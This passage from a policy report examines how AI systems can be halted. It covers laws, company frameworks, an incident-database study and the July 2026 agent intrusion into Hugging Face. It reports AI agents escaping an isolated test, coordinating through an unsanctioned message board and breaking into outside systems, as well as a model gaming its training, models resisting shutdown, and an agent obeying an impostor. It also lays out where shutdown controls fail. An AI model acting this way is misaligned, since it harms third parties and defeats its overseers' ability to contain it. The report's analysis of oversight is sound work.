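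Perez's finding holds for the text of these frameworks, with two qualifications. In its policy, Anthropic also says it is ready to consider pausing deployment, a weak promise that could cover a released model. All three companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits each of them to withdraw or recall a model, if necessary, when the company itself judges the model's systemic risks unacceptable.

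The frameworks also define the powers of senior managers more clearly than those of the staff who monitor a running model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. But the committee meets only occasionally, so this power would not help an engineer on duty at night, who might hesitate to take a product with millions of users offline, as workers at Chevron's refinery hesitated to shut down the crude unit. A company could fix this with a paragraph that names the posts that may suspend a model, protects anyone who does so in good faith, and requires a senior review within hours.

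Written triggers leave room for interpretation even before a release. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet tighter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued development. OpenAI could argue that failing to rule out a level is different from reaching it. A threshold meant to guard against catastrophe should be written in advance to cover this case, probably by requiring development to stop.

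Companies also halt work without disclosing it at the time. In August Anthropic disclosed two such decisions. In February it had rolled back part of one model's training after finding that the model was gaming its training tasks, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. These decisions were sensible, but outsiders could not learn from them at the time or compare them with cases in which the company had continued.

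Anthropic was more open in the autumn. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

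The delay was costly enough to take seriously, and it shows that a company can hold back without being ordered to. It may have little effect on the wider danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably because other work continues. The delay also did not halt anything already in use. Anthropic chose when to delay, will judge for itself whether the filters are good enough, and could reverse its decision at any time without breaking a law.

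The table compares the laws in force with the AI Kill Switch Act, California's recommendations and the companies' own rules.

| Instrument and status | Tool | Authority | Trigger | Review | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (law, with a proposed delay) | Stop button; suspension of the deployer's own use | The deployer and its assigned overseer | Reason to think that proper use may present a risk | None required before the halt | Not specified |
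| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 82 (law) | Correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | National authorities | An authority's finding of risk | National courts; the Commission if other states object | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (law) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | European Commission | Usually an evaluation that finds a serious risk | EU courts | Not specified |
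| Korea's informatization act, Article 60 (law) | Emergency shutdown | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The recipient may claim good cause | Not specified |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 (law) | Suspension or recall of a system | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | Not set out in the article | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Graded measures, up to shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Not specified |
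| California's November report (recommendation) | Least restrictive effective measure, up to shutdown | State officials, if the company fails to act | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control | A court, while the order stays in force unless the court suspends it | State cancels the order when the imminent danger has passed |
| Company frameworks (voluntary) | Delay of development or release | Company leadership | The company's own finding on capability or risk | Internal, including the board at OpenAI | The company decides |

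## Whether AI lacks the means to stop or the authority to use them

Most of the laws and bills above say who may order a halt, but an order is useless if nobody has the technical means to carry it out. Before creating more powers or requiring more shutdown mechanisms, a legislator would want to know whether people more often lack the authority or the means to stop AI when it does harm. Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit group's public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses.

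### Perez's study of AI incidents

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model independently coded every incident from the same reports. Perez settled most of their disagreements with rules he had registered in advance and decided some of the harder cases himself. He excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

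In 972 of these incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. A stop had to interrupt the harm, so withdrawing a system afterwards did not count. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez counts this as an incident without a stop.

Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents:

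| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

The first row includes Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, and the second includes the grounding of the 737 MAX. Built-in cutoffs, the closest to a literal kill switch, account for only 13% of the stops.

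The models also classified the 972 incidents without a stop by whether anyone could have stopped the system. In 340 of them, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent because either the authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing. The study classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

### The reversal for agentic systems

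The overall result suggests that lawmakers should mainly create authority, but the balance between missing means and missing authority changes sharply with the kind of system and the kind of harm. The table divides the same 632 incidents by each.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By autonomy** | | | |
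| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Perez concludes that the law should first require companies to build and maintain the means to stop agentic systems. That may be right, but these figures support it less than they seem to, because Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agentic incidents that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents of the kind that could empty a bank account.

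"Missing technology" can also mean that a system has the means to stop but cannot detect when it should. One of the 126 technology cases is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. The car had brakes but lacked software that could recognise the danger in time, so requiring a stop button would not have helped.

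Agentic systems were also stopped more often (32%) than systems that assist a human decision (23%) or non-agentic ones (18%). Perez does not know why. One possible reason is that driverless cars often need permits, which officials can suspend.

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, but Perez found only two incidents in the database that he would class as resistance. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising an unrelated political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

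### How far the numbers can be trusted

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because most incidents had no stop, and two coders who usually answered "no stop" would often match by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Perez gives no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology.

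Much of the disagreement was about systems whose owner could have switched them off but had no duty to. One model might code such an incident as an available stop that nobody used, and the other as a case where nobody had the authority to require one. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. If no other rule applied, Perez counted a stop as available, so his figure of 632 is cautious. But the boundary is still unclear. He classes COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict reoffending, as a case of missing authority. Yet Wisconsin's highest court heard a challenge to its use in sentencing and allowed it to continue, so one could say that a court had the authority and declined to use it.

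An owner seldom needs permission to switch off its own system, so in many of the 506 incidents, presumably nobody else had the power to make the owner do it.

Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake. He had picked these incidents because they were difficult and important, so the share he changed is not an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset.

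One coding rule strongly affects the main result. Perez told the models to attribute harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, to a lack of authority. He reasoned that victims mainly lacked a law requiring someone to remove the content and a remedy that worked across borders. But he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, so one could also attribute the harm to a lack of technology.

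Perez searched the models' explanations and found that both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 authority cases. If those 249 cases counted as missing technology, authority would be missing in only 257 of the 632 incidents, or 41%. Excluding them gives 257 of 383, or 67%. Perez reports a milder test that reclassifies only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, which lowers the share from 80% to 68%. The claim that AI mostly lacks authority therefore depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes. The reversal for agentic systems depends on this much less, because few deepfakes involve agentic systems such as self-driving cars.

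The database also consists of things that went wrong, so it usually leaves out cases in which someone stopped a system in time, such as a safety driver braking before a crash. The 80% figure therefore describes reported incidents and doesn't measure how often people successfully stop AI systems. Within those limits, it is fairly stable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without Perez intervening, 83% had no stop.

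### Six places to stop an AI agent

Only six of the agentic technology cases are software agents, so how these agents work is better evidence than the cases. An AI agent has at least two parts: a language model that produces text, and an ordinary program that turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or a payment. If the model writes that it refuses to stop, this has no effect unless the program acts on those words. Cancelling the program's passwords will therefore block its access whatever the model writes. The difficulty is that the parts usually run on different companies' machines.

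Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue or remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Access to tools and accounts | Deployer | The program may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
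| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program and the actions it has already requested |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls limit who can buy chips, not what existing chips do |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, while the cut may corrupt the logs |

None of the laws in force that Perez surveyed covers the server running the program, the chips or the power supply.

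Comparisons with reactors and aircraft weaken here. A reactor's operator controls the rods, the pumps and the building, and can carry out the entire shutdown alone, while stopping an AI agent may require several companies to act at once. Suppose a complete halt requires four companies, and each responds within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others. All four would respond in time in about 66% of emergencies (0.9⁴). If either of two equally reliable, independent cutoffs were enough to prevent the harm, the figure would be 99%. Designers should therefore look for overlapping cutoffs that each work alone, such as cancelling an agent's passwords and blocking its network connection.

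A regulator can ground every aircraft of a type because each one is a physical object with a registered operator. A model's weights are a file, and once a developer has released them publicly, it can obey an order to delete its own copy but cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. Even a model that stays private can run in data centres around the world. In KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen contrasts such a model with an assembly line, whose machines share one source of power.

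Airlines also have maintenance engineers and flight-data monitoring, so they know enough about their aircraft to challenge the manufacturer, and independent investigators can challenge both. A bank that uses an AI agent usually can't inspect the model inside it. The EU AI Act can even separate the duty to act from the ability to do so, because a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The original firm must help the new provider comply, but it may still be the only one able to stop the model.

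Finally, an order to stop can come too late to prevent the harm. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Stopping it prevents further sales but doesn't reverse the earlier ones. In another, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent wouldn't restart the plants, and the water supply would take days to recover. Grounding an aircraft type after a crash still prevents the next one, but an agent may have done all its damage before an official has read the first report.

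### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how divided control works in practice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. By Perez's account, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another set up a message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for information that would help them with the test.

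The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of an internal server. It takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
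| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| July 19 | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the test runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model the agents ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own servers, and had begun containing the damage before the two companies made contact.

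Hugging Face could do this because it controlled the systems under attack. It did not need to identify the intruder, just as a bank can freeze an account without knowing who stole the card. But it could stop only the attack on itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another company. On July 19 they were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to call, and OpenAI had not yet made the connection itself, so even an official with unlimited authority to halt AI systems would not have known where to send the order.

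OpenAI had both the means and the authority to stop the test on June 27, three weeks before it did. In Perez's scheme this would count as an available stop that went unused, so the best-known failure of AI agents doesn't fit his general pattern for agentic systems. The decision to continue was more understandable than it now looks, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity and staff could easily explain the alert away. But responders had found agents passing messages through a shared server, which the test did not call for.

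Part of the problem was that, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know in early July how significant the message board was. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and to clarify who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. This suggests that responsibility for these decisions was unclear in June.

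The restart on July 7 was also a mistake. OpenAI had closed the route the agents used, but the agents were still inclined to look for another, and they found one the next day. OpenAI's repair gave far less general protection than the steel box around the Boeing 787's batteries.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the automated development of AI. Such proposals often draw on the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from that history and found that they disagree considerably about which parts carry over.

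The best-known proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Supporters want it to set safety standards, inspect facilities and promote safe uses. Critics point out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, and that uranium is much easier to track than software. AI also changes faster than international bodies do, and private companies lead its development. After 1945, governments had seen what an atomic bomb could do, but they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz reports that many researchers would therefore combine features of several institutions instead of copying one.

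Most researchers treat the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. It failed, partly because the Soviet Union thought it would make American dominance permanent. Other countries would have the same suspicion about an international body with the power to halt AI if a country whose companies were far ahead designed the rules. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful, but only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

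Researchers disagree most about verification. Some doubt that inspectors could ever check AI as well as they check missiles. In a 2023 study of arms control, Mauricio Baker thinks they could if they focused on the advanced chips that large models need and few companies make. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but warn that chips give off no radiation to detect and that releasing a model's weights has no real nuclear equivalent. Someone who downloads the weights does not need the thousands of chips used to train them.

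*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) develops the chip approach into a "pause button" for training. Chips would be unable to exceed a set amount of computation or would need a licence to keep working, and a registry would track who owned them. The paper uses "governance" to mean setting the rules, which this report treats as part of regulation, and makes enforcement and verification separate stages. It acknowledges that a fixed limit would become outdated as developers learned to train better models with less computation, and proposes that a panel of experts revise it. That panel would hold much of the real authority over the pause. The button could stop developers from training a dangerous model, but it would do little about one that people had already downloaded.

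Researchers are more optimistic about domestic safety rules. Nuclear regulators require a company to show that its plant is safe enough, and several works in the review propose putting the same burden on AI developers. Others propose copying near-miss reporting or nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible and requires it to carry insurance.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This seems right, as long as people use the history to test proposals and not just to make them sound established. The reactor comparison supports choosing triggers in advance and keeping cutoffs independent of each other, but it offers no guidance on shutting down an AI system that anyone can copy.

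### Perez's proposals

Perez would replace the single kill switch with duties for every party that controls part of an agent. Each would have to maintain the means to stop its part and use them when ordered. Before deployment, the companies involved would agree on a binding plan for stopping the agent together.

One argument for a binding plan comes from the response to the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008. Security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary coalition to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would leave.

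Perez would also let a public agency order cloud providers, model hosts and similar companies to interrupt a particular activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other customers and expire after a short time unless the agency showed it was still needed. It would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that they had been met. Nearly every law and bill compared above lacks this last requirement.

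Stop commands would need authentication. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave a stranger its administrator privileges after he changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants both the identity check and the means of carrying out an order to be outside the agent's control.

To improve the evidence for halting a system, companies that deploy AI would see the test records of the systems they use. They would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU AI Act requires them to tell the provider first. If a deployer supplied credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority would have to evaluate the system and issue a decision with reasons by a deadline. This would make it harder for an agency to drop a warning without a record, as happened at Davis-Besse.

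The rest of the plan assumes that some halts will fail:

- Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would have a manual stop that anyone present could use.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service while an AI system was down.
- Some actions would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could cancel a transfer or recover a deleted file.
- Institutions would keep copies of essential records where no agent could reach them.

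The delay may be the most valuable of these because it helps even if nobody notices the problem at first. But people use agents partly for their speed, and Perez would limit the delay to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait.

Some of the proposals would have helped more than others in the Hugging Face intrusion. The duty to maintain a means of stopping would have changed little, because OpenAI already had one. An agency could not have used its emergency power before somebody traced the agents. A binding trigger inside OpenAI would probably have helped more, if it had required the test to stop on June 27 until a senior person reviewed the alert. Perez's proposals on evidence are the closest to this, but they mostly concern systems that companies have already deployed, and these agents were in an internal test.

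### The dangers of a master switch

Power over infrastructure is more dangerous to grant than power over one model, because a cloud provider may host a hospital's records and a newspaper's website alongside the agent an official wants to stop. This strengthens Thierer's concern that a government might misuse a kill switch. Perez's limits on the order would help, but reasons and reviews mostly matter after the order takes effect. A government that wanted to silence a service for the last three days of an election campaign could shut it down before any court ruled. One remedy would be to let an official act alone only for a few hours and only against a named activity, and to require a judge's approval for anything longer or broader.

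A central switch can also fail. Perez warns that a single authority would need working contacts at every site and would have to stop the sites in the right order and check that each had stopped. Giving several agencies the power would avoid dependence on one office but make coordination even harder. Each additional person who can order a stop is also another person an impostor could pose as.

If chips need regular permission to keep running, an AI system stops unless someone renews its authorisation, so a slow or unsure regulator does not leave it running. Perez discusses this design favourably. But if the renewal service broke down or an attacker took it over, every data centre that depended on it could stop at once. The attackers who used the Triton malware at the Saudi plant targeted its safety controllers for a similar reason, since controlling the emergency system gives an attacker control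 of the plant.

There is also a risk that an off switch might not work in practice. Bergen told KPBS that for large language models "no one actually knows what that technically would mean". This is too pessimistic about models on their developer's own servers, since Anthropic took two offline in an evening, but it is fair for models with public weights or agents spread across several companies. A law should therefore specify what has to stop and how soon, and require companies to demonstrate the shutdown in a drill. Perez adds that the authority itself should be able to do its job without the AI systems it may have to shut down.
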